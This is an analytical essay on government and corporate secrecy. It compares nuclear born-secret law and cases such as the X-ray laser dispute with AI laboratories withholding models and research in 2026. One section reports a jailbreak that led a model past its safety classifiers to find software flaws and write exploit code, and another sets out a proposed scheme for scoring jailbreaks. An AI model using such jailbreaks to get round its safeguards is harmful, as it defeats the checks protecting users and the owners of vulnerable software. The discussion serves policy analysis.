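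Galison estimates that the secret literature is five to ten times larger than the open literature in libraries. This counts pages, which exaggerates the amount of secret knowledge, since officials made about 126 derivative classification decisions for each original one in 2001. The backlog of documents awaiting review matters more to the argument about permanence than the total does, because a secret that nobody will have time to review lasts indefinitely, even though no official has decided that it should. Galison's conclusion is more cautious than the critics' claim, because he writes that secrecy threatens democracy "if pressed too hard and too deeply", which allows for limited secrecy.

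### What born-secret law adds

Someone denied access to an ordinary government secret can try to work out the facts independently and publish them. Born-secret law blocks this, at least on paper. Galison points out that he could break the law just by keeping his own notes on a new idea about hydrogen bomb design.

For some technology, the rule applies only when the work succeeds. Researchers may openly study new ways of separating uranium isotopes until a method shows a "reasonable potential" for producing useful quantities, when it becomes Restricted Data. One official classifier called this reaching "adolescence". An outsider can therefore work on a subject in public for years, then lose the right to discuss it just when it becomes important to policy.

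Suppose a private physicist finds a flaw in the government's reasoning about a weapon but cannot explain it without revealing Restricted Data. The physicist can say only that others would agree if they knew the same facts. Insiders usually defend their views the same way, but a private person has no office or reputation to make people accept this defence. Officials may not confirm or correct the claim either, so the public hears only an unsupported accusation.

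In 1979 Howard Morland and Erwin Knoll argued that public debate needed the technical details. Judge Warren doubted this, and for most questions about the arms race he was probably right. But he did not ask who could challenge officials when they justified a policy with facts that only they could discuss. An outsider needs the technical details to do that.

The rule has done less in practice than its wording allows. In 1979 the government obtained court orders against *The Progressive* and *The Daily Californian*, but it dropped its case against *The Progressive* once another newspaper had printed Charles Hansen's letter. In the 1980s William Arkin, a former army intelligence officer, published the numbers and locations of American nuclear weapons, gathered from public sources. It is harder to know how often the rule has discouraged people from writing anything at all, since they leave no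 record.

### Secrecy inside the wartime project

The Manhattan Project shows that secrecy can keep insiders from knowing about one another's work. General Groves kept even his leading scientists from knowing the whole project. He later said there was so much of scientific interest that they would otherwise "just be frittering from one thing to another" and never do their own jobs. Only a small group at the top could see how the parts fitted together, so only that group could judge whether Groves was running the project well.

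Leo Szilard blamed the slow American start on compartments, the wartime need-to-know divisions. In Senate testimony in December 1945, he noted that British scientists worked without them and were "able to put two and two together" in 1941. He claimed that if the Americans had done the same in the autumn of 1940, they would probably have had atomic bombs before the invasion of Europe. This estimate is speculation, and Szilard had already spent years fighting official control of the project. He also offered evidence that is easier to check. Colleagues from other sites came to his office and told him things he had no right to know, on the understanding that he would not tell the Army who had said them.

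One such breach affected the course of the work, Szilard testified. Groves knew in December 1942 that the Navy had a pilot plant for enriching uranium, but the project did not adopt the method until 1944. Szilard said that at least two scientists had broken the rules to get the idea to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Oppenheimer's laboratory then officially requested the information it already had and studied it. An Army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week. Ross Gunn, a Navy scientist working on enrichment, had asked the Manhattan Project for information and apparently never received any.

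Compartments could hide dangers as well as opportunities. The chemist Harold Urey testified that staff at one Oak Ridge plant learned of the risk of an accidental chain reaction only because a visitor from Los Alamos happened to mention it. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* treats this story with caution, because the staff already knew that such accidents were possible and later measurements showed that the original equipment would have been safe.

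Groves did make an important exception at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer persuaded him that the scientists would make no progress unless they could talk freely, and the leaders of the laboratory's research divisions met regularly to share problems. This suggests that insiders can reduce the damage secrecy does to their own work. They had no comparable reason to let in outsiders, whose help they didn't need to finish the bomb.

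Critics who think secrecy protects those in charge can cite the remark by Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, about avoiding interference with the command. Nichols plainly did see secrecy as a way to protect managers, but he didn't think the government could impose it whenever it liked. His remark was part of an answer to the Secretary of the Air Force, who had asked him about creating a similar organisation to develop guided missiles. Nichols thought that setting up such secrecy in peacetime was impossible: "You can only do it in time of war."

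### Complexity and replacement

The difficulty of understanding nuclear weapons could also explain expert control over them, but secrecy adds a separate obstacle to public judgment. Most citizens could not judge a bomb design even if the government published it, and they cannot follow most open physics either. Yet people can judge difficult work indirectly. A patient who can't assess a surgeon's technique can ask another surgeon for an opinion, or find out how many of the first surgeon's patients recovered. When work is secret, independent experts cannot examine it, and the record of success and failure may also be secret.

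Complexity explains more than secrecy does about why outsiders cannot take over. According to Shapin, Wellerstein believes that export controls, treaties and access to materials mattered more to the spread of nuclear weapons than information did, and that ending nuclear secrecy tomorrow would not make the world measurably more dangerous. If he is right, ending it would not make outsiders measurably more able to run a weapons programme either, because they would still lack the plants, the uranium and the practical skill. So secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to judging the insiders than to replacing them, since facts are most of what people need to judge them but only a small part of what they need to replace them.

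Defenders also point out that insiders are not a united group. Hans Bethe and Ray Kidder knew the secret of the hydrogen bomb and disagreed about whether the government should protect it. Edward Teller opposed secrecy, though a former Livermore director told Wellerstein that Teller's real aim was to get every applied science department in America working on nuclear weapons. Galison put the number of people holding clearances at about four million, too many to share one interest. But need-to-know rules divide them into much smaller groups, and arguments between insiders help the public only if the public can hear them. Some of the Bethe-Kidder letters stayed secret for 22 years.

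Outsiders do replace insiders. Kissinger, for example, was a professor when he entered the government. Critics reply with Ellsberg's warning that newcomers start looking down on outsiders about two weeks after reading the files. If he was right, elections and resignations change who holds the position, but the new people soon behave much like the old ones. An organisation can also withdraw a dissenter's clearance. But the critics' reply depends heavily on Ellsberg's account of how people change, and newcomers who arrive with a president's authority have more freedom to resist than a junior analyst.

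### Whether elected officials can set the goals

A third objection is that democracy does not need the public, or even its representatives, to understand the technology. A president can decide that the country should have fewer weapons, and Congress can cut funding for them, without knowing any physics. The objection is a good one when the only secrets are technical. But in several important cases, elected officials or voters lacked facts that anyone could have understood.

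Groves counted seven members of Congress who had been officially told about the atomic bomb as it neared completion. According to Shapin, the project's leaders worried that if too many officials knew, Congress might think the weapon a waste of money and stop funding it. Roosevelt never told his vice-president, Harry Truman, who had investigated rumours of the project as a senator and learned the truth only after he became president.

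In 1951 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme, asked the Defense Department how many nuclear weapons the country had, of what kinds and where. Roebke writes that the law gave them the right to know. Defense Secretary George Marshall refused, saying that revealing the figures even to people with top-secret clearance would endanger a country at war. The committee members could not evaluate the programme properly without those figures.

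Voters were in a similar position in 1960, when the challenger's party claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Secret flights over Soviet territory had gathered evidence that it was not, but the governing party's candidate could not say so. The challenger, John F. Kennedy, won very narrowly, and *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* says that secrecy may have affected the result. Secrecy did not make the governing party's control permanent, and it may even have helped to end it, but voters made their choice without evidence that the government had.

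Elected officials can therefore set goals without knowing how a bomb works, but they need to know how many bombs exist and what the programme costs. A rule that covers "all data" about the manufacture or use of atomic weapons does not separate these two kinds of fact. Supporters of hazard-based secrecy could accept most of the critics' point by agreeing to publish numbers, costs and failures while protecting designs. However, Marshall's answer shows that officials can claim the numbers are dangerous too.

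### Telling secrecy's effect from complexity's

The two explanations predict different things, and it is possible to look for cases where only one of the causes changes.

| What happens | If complexity is the main cause | If secrecy is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trained experts without clearance assess an official claim | They do about as well as insiders with similar training | They do much worse |
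| People with clearance but no training assess it | They still depend on experts | They can judge for themselves |
| Officials declassify a subject | Few new critics appear | Independent experts enter and find old errors |
| Officials make an open subject secret | Outside criticism stays about the same | Outside criticism dries up |

The last two comparisons are the most useful in principle, because the decision does not change how difficult the subject is. Isotope separation would suit the fourth row, since the same method passes from open research to Restricted Data when it starts to work. A researcher could count the independent specialists who publish on the method before and after that point. Classification might not explain all of a decline, though, because a method that works also attracts investors and government laboratories, which may hire those specialists away.

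Some evidence already supports the third row. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* cites a 1970 advisory report to the Pentagon that said the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew significantly after the government released its wartime research in 1946. This suggests that outsiders will use knowledge when they get it, but it is weaker evidence that they will judge the insiders. Declassified fields are also an imperfect sample, because officials usually release what they have least reason to protect.

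The *Progressive* case bears on the first two rows. Secrecy kept the Argonne physicists from judging whether Morland's description was accurate, and complexity kept the government witness who had no scientific training from judging it. Once DeVolpi and Marsh had clearances, they could check the officials' claims about Hansen's letter against the secret briefs. They were only two people, and they were working for the magazine's side, but only their access to secret material had changed, not their training.

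## The AI laboratories' case for withholding research

The companies that build the most capable AI systems withhold some of their research, mostly by choice, since no American statute makes it secret in the way the Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear data secret. They say that people could misuse the knowledge, foreign states could steal it, and rivals could copy it. Leo Szilard had a similar worry about the misuse of nuclear research. Protection against rivals is an ordinary business reason that would apply even if the research were harmless.

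A company can withhold its training methods, a model's parameters, a whole model, the details of its tests for dangerous abilities, or the results an unreleased model has produced. The case for secrecy is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Training methods

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit that encouraged its researchers to publish. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote to other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. He took the "open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from the technology, and he thought this did not require sharing the science. He favoured sharing everything for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI made the email public in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), during a dispute with Musk, who had received it.

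The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) said that OpenAI expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. A year later it released a language model, GPT-2, in stages. The charter did not give competition as a reason to publish less, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited both competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. In the month the report came out, Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that safety would become more important. His answer is useful evidence because either reason could lead a laboratory to withhold research, and outsiders usually can't tell which one did.

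Google DeepMind's reported limits were more openly commercial. According to the Financial Times' *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (2025), the laboratory had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and to make researchers persuade more colleagues before they could publish. A single unnamed employee said it had blocked a paper that made its Gemini model look bad beside its rivals. If that is true, the motive resembles the Atomic Energy Commission's when it hid the plutonium injections to avoid bad publicity, although the paper concerned a product, not injured patients.

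### Parameters and whole models

A model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's monitoring, and can often train away its refusals. A company can't take the parameters back once they are published or stolen. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's stronger measures against theft.

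Those measures may not stop the thieves who matter most. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters, whose summary appears in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, could not verify it. If it is right, secrecy keeps the parameters from critics and ordinary criminals more reliably than from the states the laboratories fear. In the rule for withholding, q, the chance that dangerous users get the information anyway, is highest for a skilled intelligence service.

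A company can also offer a model to the public while withholding some of its capabilities. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the restriction to Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

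The main difference between the two versions is the classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In effect, the company chose to overclassify and accepted that users would complain. Anthropic tells Fable's users when it blocks a request and passes the request to a weaker model, whereas Senator Moynihan complained that citizens often don't know government secrecy applies to them.

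OpenAI similarly divided access in September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, and OpenAI said it planned to widen access later.

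Such restrictions are better evidence of sincere concern than silence about training methods, because the company gives up sales. Szilard's secrecy was more believable for the same reason. But the company's sacrifice is hard to measure. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, an opinion column from July 2026, notes that the government's alarm over Mythos was excellent marketing for Anthropic.

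### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government decided that even the public version was too widely available. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order told the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone.

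The government used export control law, which normally governs the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, treats the order as an escalation in the use of these controls on AI. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a technology vendor's blog post, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter, a Commerce Department notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export.

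Anthropic, which was itself keeping Mythos from the public, said the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It worked out that the concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found one that led Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

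Anthropic argued, as the physicist Ray Kidder had for *The Progressive*, that the information was available elsewhere. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. This is strong evidence if the tests were sound, but the company ran them itself and the government never published its own assessment. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, had found both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

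The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day, though most customers still could not use Mythos. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. By Anthropic's account, the technique had exposed no capability that other models lacked, so the new classifier inconvenienced users and removed little danger.

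The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised designated agencies early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat reports before publication. Some of this continued work already under way. The settlement gave more officials access to the withheld material but did not change the public's access. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

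OpenAI accepted closer supervision without an order. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access and, for the first time, let the government vet its partners one by one. Critics called the government's orders a de facto licensing scheme, according to *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says Washington had asked for the limits on GPT-5.6.

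Anthropic's June statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process was statutory, transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". The White House instead produced a voluntary framework for evaluating new models, which it finished by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would begin using them.

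Semafor's *View*, a column on the decision, observes that nobody approves medicines by a secret method. It still defends the White House, arguing that officials have little to hide yet and that early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities is worth keeping private. That is a good reason to protect the test results but a poor one to hide the procedure, because the government could publish what companies must submit, and who decides, without revealing what any model can do.

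### Scoring a jailbreak

Laboratories usually publish the conclusions of their tests for dangerous abilities and leave out details that would help an attacker. Anthropic described the Amazon technique only in outline. It also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak goes well beyond what existing tools can do |
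| Breadth | It works for many different kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs little skill or effort |
| Discoverability | The technique is already widely known |

The proposal resembles the left side of the rule for withholding because its criteria include what the attacker gains over existing tools and how much harm could follow. The proposal's last criterion is a reason to keep jailbreaks secret, because publishing a technique makes it easier to obtain and so raises its score. But the proposal has no equivalent of C, the harm done by withholding. Anthropic acknowledged elsewhere that blocking harmless requests frustrates users, but a company that followed the scores alone would consider only the danger.

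### Results from unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so withholding the model hinders them less than it might seem.

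Some mathematical results are dangerous in themselves. Encryption relies on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a new solution can be used to attack the messages and bank accounts that encryption protects. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack, found by unreleased models, on encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers judged it impractical. Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of sensitive networks to upgrade their encryption at once because AI companies had privately disclosed other weaknesses. *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, reports that an official refused to name the companies. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which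 the NSA and two other bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Raw Story's *'Take this seriously'* (2026) quotes their explanation that researchers had made them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses affect some of the encryption that now protects the internet but not the newer standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

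This is the laboratories' best case for withholding, because the harm could reach almost anyone and a remedy exists but takes time to install. Adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warned in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. New encryption can't protect data they have already copied, but keeping the code-breaking method secret might delay them in reading it.

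The same facts suggest that the secret won't last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third group could too, and CBS News points out that hackers might steal any new code-breaking method from the laboratories. The partial warning also caused problems. Caputo and colleagues report that mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, while cryptocurrencies plunged. The warning also alerted adversaries that there was something to look for, a risk that Bostrom called an attention hazard. Officials probably had to accept this risk, since they could hardly ask the world to replace its encryption without giving a reason.

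The government may already have gone further. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed or denied the request. In HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supports part of the story, saying that there had been a discovery and that it was "new" and "valid".

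### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told a technology conference on 30 June that it would not be misplaced to call the leading models' capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Fable was still offline at the time, and AFP took the remark as a tacit defence of the government's hard line. The laboratories' leaders also use the comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff and compares himself to Szilard, according to Dnes.bg, a Bulgarian news site that summarised a *Foreign Affairs* analysis.

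The *Foreign Affairs* analysis objects that inspectors can track the materials for a bomb, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model can copy, transfer and adapt it. This difference strengthens the argument for guarding a model's parameters. Someone who steals them needs only computers to run the model, while a government that stole a bomb design still needed uranium, factories and practical skill. Training methods are more like the principle of the hydrogen bomb, because a reader still needs data, money and many specialised chips to use them. Publishing a training method should therefore be less dangerous than publishing a trained model.

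Other differences weaken the comparison. No AI disaster has yet shown what the harm would be, as Hiroshima did for the bomb, so estimates of H are less certain. AI also has uses in almost every part of the economy, so more is lost by withholding it. Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful, general and improvable tool to the public. She thinks the comparison helps in one respect, by drawing attention to how much depends on one person's decision. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a company can decide to release a model.

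The government's position has also changed. It started and ran the Manhattan Project and, according to an essay in Mint, understood exactly the science involved. In 2026 private companies did the research, and the government had to ask them for access. Officials in Washington are therefore partly outsiders themselves, which helps explain why the June settlement was mostly about giving them access.

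### The case for open research

Defenders of openness argue that secrecy creates its own danger. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) against proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that such models are general tools, like computers, and that no developer can make one harmless in every use. He thought controls on development would give large companies and governments the full versions and leave everyone else with restricted ones. The more powerful the technology, the more power those few would gain. Three years later, Mythos and Fable came close to the arrangement he described, though Anthropic's reason for the restrictions was a specific ability to attack software.

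The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, with Rishi Bommasani and many others, argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, should be judged by their marginal risk. This is the extra danger they pose compared with web searches and other existing tools. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. In terms of the rule for withholding, they were asking for evidence about q and Δp. Anthropic used the same reasoning in June 2026, when it objected that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report.

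In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor added that a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so they would put most defences where the harm happens, for example in email filters. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extends this argument, generally favouring resilience over restricting AI to a few organisations, partly because society would then depend on organisations that might fail.

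Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the political argument most bluntly. In 2023 he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would end open AI research, and warned that a few companies would then control the systems through which people get much of their information. He also had a commercial interest in the question, since Meta was releasing the parameters of its own models at the time, but his point about control does not depend on his motives.

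The laboratories' best reply is that models have become much more capable since 2024, when it was reasonable to doubt that a language model added much to a web search. A model that can exploit software better than nearly all human experts adds a great deal, at least until weaker models catch up. A company can widen access to a model in stages, but nobody can withdraw published parameters if the model proves more dangerous than estimated. Giving Mythos to defenders first also lets them repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

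Anthropic also has a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. It watches patterns of use over time and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. For Mythos, it checks the customer instead of trying to infer intent from each request, which is how a security clearance works. This is a reasonable response to the technical problem, but it doesn't answer Howard's objection, because the company and now the government choose who gets the stronger tool.

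The laboratories therefore have a good case for withholding the parameters of models with dangerous abilities and for delaying results like those on encryption. Their case for keeping training methods secret is much weaker, because they have cited competition as a reason alongside safety or ahead of it. The danger of some research does not justify blocking a paper for making a product look bad.

### Born secrets and company secrets

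Restricted Data and the AI secrets of 2026 differ most in whom they bind.

| | Who decides | Legal basis | Does it cover an outsider's own discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | Congress, by definition, and then the Department of Energy | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Yes, as the government reads the Act |
| A laboratory's own secrecy | The company | Contracts and trade-secret law, which bind its staff and partners | No |
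| The access order of June 2026 | The Commerce Department | Export control law | No, it applied to two models from one company |
| The reported NSA request | The agency asks and the companies choose | None disclosed | No |

If an AI laboratory withholds a weakness it has found in encryption, a university mathematician who finds the same weakness can still publish it, and export regulations generally do not cover published information. The born-secret rule, at least on paper, bars a physicist from publishing a new idea about the hydrogen bomb. The laboratories' secrecy thus lacks the feature of the rule that critics find hardest to accept, its reach over people who work out an idea on their own.

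The AI laboratories' secrecy lacks the limits that officials have added to nuclear secrecy, such as the ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment. No statute requires a laboratory's managers to justify a decision to withhold a paper or to review that decision later.

No known government action in 2026 classified AI research. The executive order on ordinary secrets covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it, so it normally doesn't cover a company's independent work. If a research team coordinated closely with the NSA, its work might be covered, depending on the terms, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's contracts with private companies once brought their discoveries under its rules.

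## Can people outside still judge the insiders?

People who want some knowledge kept secret and people who fear that secrecy entrenches its keepers can agree that nobody should publish a bomb design, but they disagree about whether outsiders can then tell how well the insiders are doing their job. Defenders of secrecy can cite Howard Morland, who pieced together much of a closely guarded secret without a clearance. But reconstructing a technique takes a different ability from judging a decision. A physicist might work out how a weapon functions and still not know whether the government should spend billions on the next one, while a member of Congress who knows no physics can often judge the spending from a few true facts.

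### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s the Livermore laboratory was working on an X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion to fire X-rays at enemy missiles. Edward Teller, one of Livermore's founders, promoted it in Washington. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a huge missile defence programme, soon nicknamed "Star Wars". Four years later Roy Woodruff, the associate director who had been in charge of the laser research, wrote in a confidential memo that it was reasonable to think Teller's talk with Reagan had been a major factor. The Los Angeles Times (1988) printed part of the memo.

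Woodruff objected mainly to letters that Teller wrote after the speech. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reconstructed the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). In December 1983 Teller told Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that three measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he wrote to the chief arms control negotiator, Paul Nitze, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, about a far brighter version, Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles rose within its view.

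Woodruff called such statements "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". He drafted a letter to Keyworth explaining that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the laser. In a second draft, to Nitze, he wrote that at current funding even the original design, Excalibur, would not reach its brightness goal that century. He thought the desk-sized weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely." Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that the letters not be sent, and Woodruff sent neither. Batzel told the auditors that Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist", and that Woodruff was asking Nitze for money outside the normal budget process.

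Woodruff spoke to both men, and spent about two hours with Nitze, but he left Nitze nothing in writing. He never reached McFarlane or William Casey, the CIA director, whom Teller's colleague Lowell Wood had briefed. He resigned his post in October 1985. When the dispute became public two years later, he said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* adds that the University of California, which ran Livermore, had promised him a suitable job.

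An outside physicist who wanted to answer Teller needed the test measurements and the predictions, but both were secret. Even the auditors' public report replaces important details with vague bracketed phrases. It gives Teller's date for reaching the Excalibur goal as "[in the foreseeable future]", so a reader cannot check whether the promise came true.

The auditors' findings did not fully vindicate Woodruff. Most of the statements he objected to resembled Livermore's official statements, including some of his own. In January 1984, about two weeks after drafting his correction to Keyworth, he sent Keyworth and other officials a memo that described two of the three measurements as in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, though it also warned that the laser's feasibility as a weapon was still unknown. The auditors interviewed Livermore scientists who knew the programme and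 found no general agreement about whether Teller's claims were accurate. Wood's briefing to Casey had relied partly on test results that the laboratory believed at the time and later found to be wrong.

The auditors compared Teller's and Wood's statements with the laboratory's official statements, which they accepted without further verification. They did not determine which claims were correct. The Department of Energy had already commissioned two reviews, one by a former president of another weapons laboratory and the other by a former director of Livermore. Both reviewers found Teller and Wood optimistic but thought they had spoken only for themselves. The officials who heard Teller and Wood said they had not felt misled. Representative Pete Stark called the auditors' work inaccurate, misleading and biased. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), GAO refused to retract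 it.

Secrecy kept outside physicists out of the argument, but they might not have settled it, since people with access to the evidence still disagreed. Congress could have judged the desk-sized weapon without a settled view of the physics, but it needed to know that nobody had carried out a nuclear test of Super-Excalibur when Teller wrote to Nitze. Anyone could have understood that fact, and it would have helped a foreign weapons designer very little, although Moscow would have learned something from it about American progress. In February 1986, more than a year after Teller made the claim, Batzel told a House committee that no data supported it. He later told the auditors that no data refuted it either.

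Members of Congress could learn more in private. After the *Los Angeles Times* reported a flaw in the instruments used in the tests, GAO (1986) briefed four representatives in secret. Its public letter said the instruments had no such design flaw, but that Livermore's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some data. The other members and the voters received only that summary.

### The accident study that nobody finished

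The Atomic Energy Commission also promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. In 1957 it published WASH-740, a study of the worst possible reactor accident. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. They put the chance at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, and admitted that this was an educated guess. Time magazine later judged that this hypothetical accident had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

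Congress used the study when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million that private insurers would offer. In 1964, as the act was coming up for extension, Representative Chet Holifield asked almost in passing for an update of the study. *Containing the Atom* (Walker 1992), a history of nuclear regulation sponsored by the Commission's successor, traces what happened to the update.

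Reactors had grown much larger since 1957, and the Brookhaven team refused to assume that safety equipment would work, because its task was to describe the worst case. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The team decided to leave out casualty figures, but it still calculated $17 billion in damage and told the Commission's staff that radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania. A consulting firm then studied the likelihood of a catastrophe and was 95 per cent sure that it was no more than one in 500 per reactor each year.

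The consultants' figure sounds alarming, but it mostly reflects how little experience anyone had. The firm had records from about 1,500 reactor-years, meaning the years of operation of all the reactors added together. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in that time is

(1 − p)^1500

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were one in 500, the chance of going 1,500 years without one would be about 5 per cent. A record that long would therefore rule out a yearly chance much higher than one in 500 with 95 per cent confidence. The true chance could still be far lower, and the consultants thought it was lower.

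The Commission needed an accident bad enough to justify the insurance but feared one bad enough to turn the public against reactors. It was also considering whether to license reactors in cities. One commissioner, John Palfrey, told his colleagues that the Commission was treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the manufacturers to bear without government insurance, and he wanted to publish.

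The Commission's staff showed the drafts to an industry committee, whose chairman suggested sending Congress a brief statement in place of the study. On 18 June 1965 the Commission sent a two-page letter, in which it acknowledged that the consequences of an accident could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had shown but gave no numbers. Another commissioner, James Ramey, persuaded the editors of the trade magazine *Nucleonics* to print nothing about the work. The Commission had chosen not to complete the update, and the staff member in charge told his advisory committee that it had "not in fact, been completed".

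Palfrey had mentioned the new study in a speech, and David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a planned reactor in California, asked him for a copy. Palfrey wrote back that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". In October 1965 Pesonen accused the Commission in *The Nation* of abandoning or suppressing the study. He was right, and he had needed no secret information to see that the speech and the letter did not match. But he couldn't give readers the study's figures, which stayed unpublished until 1973.

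The Commission did not need the born-secret rule to withhold any of this. It also could not claim that the figures would help anyone do harm, except that opponents might use them to frighten people. Walker thinks the Commission's worry about this was reasonable, since the numbers assumed that every safety system had failed, and later studies with better models replaced them. He also points out that scientists lost little, because the update contained no important new methods. Citizens and members of Congress lost more, because they were deciding whether to insure reactors and how close to cities to put them. The Commission could have printed the assumptions beside the numbers and let them judge for themselves.

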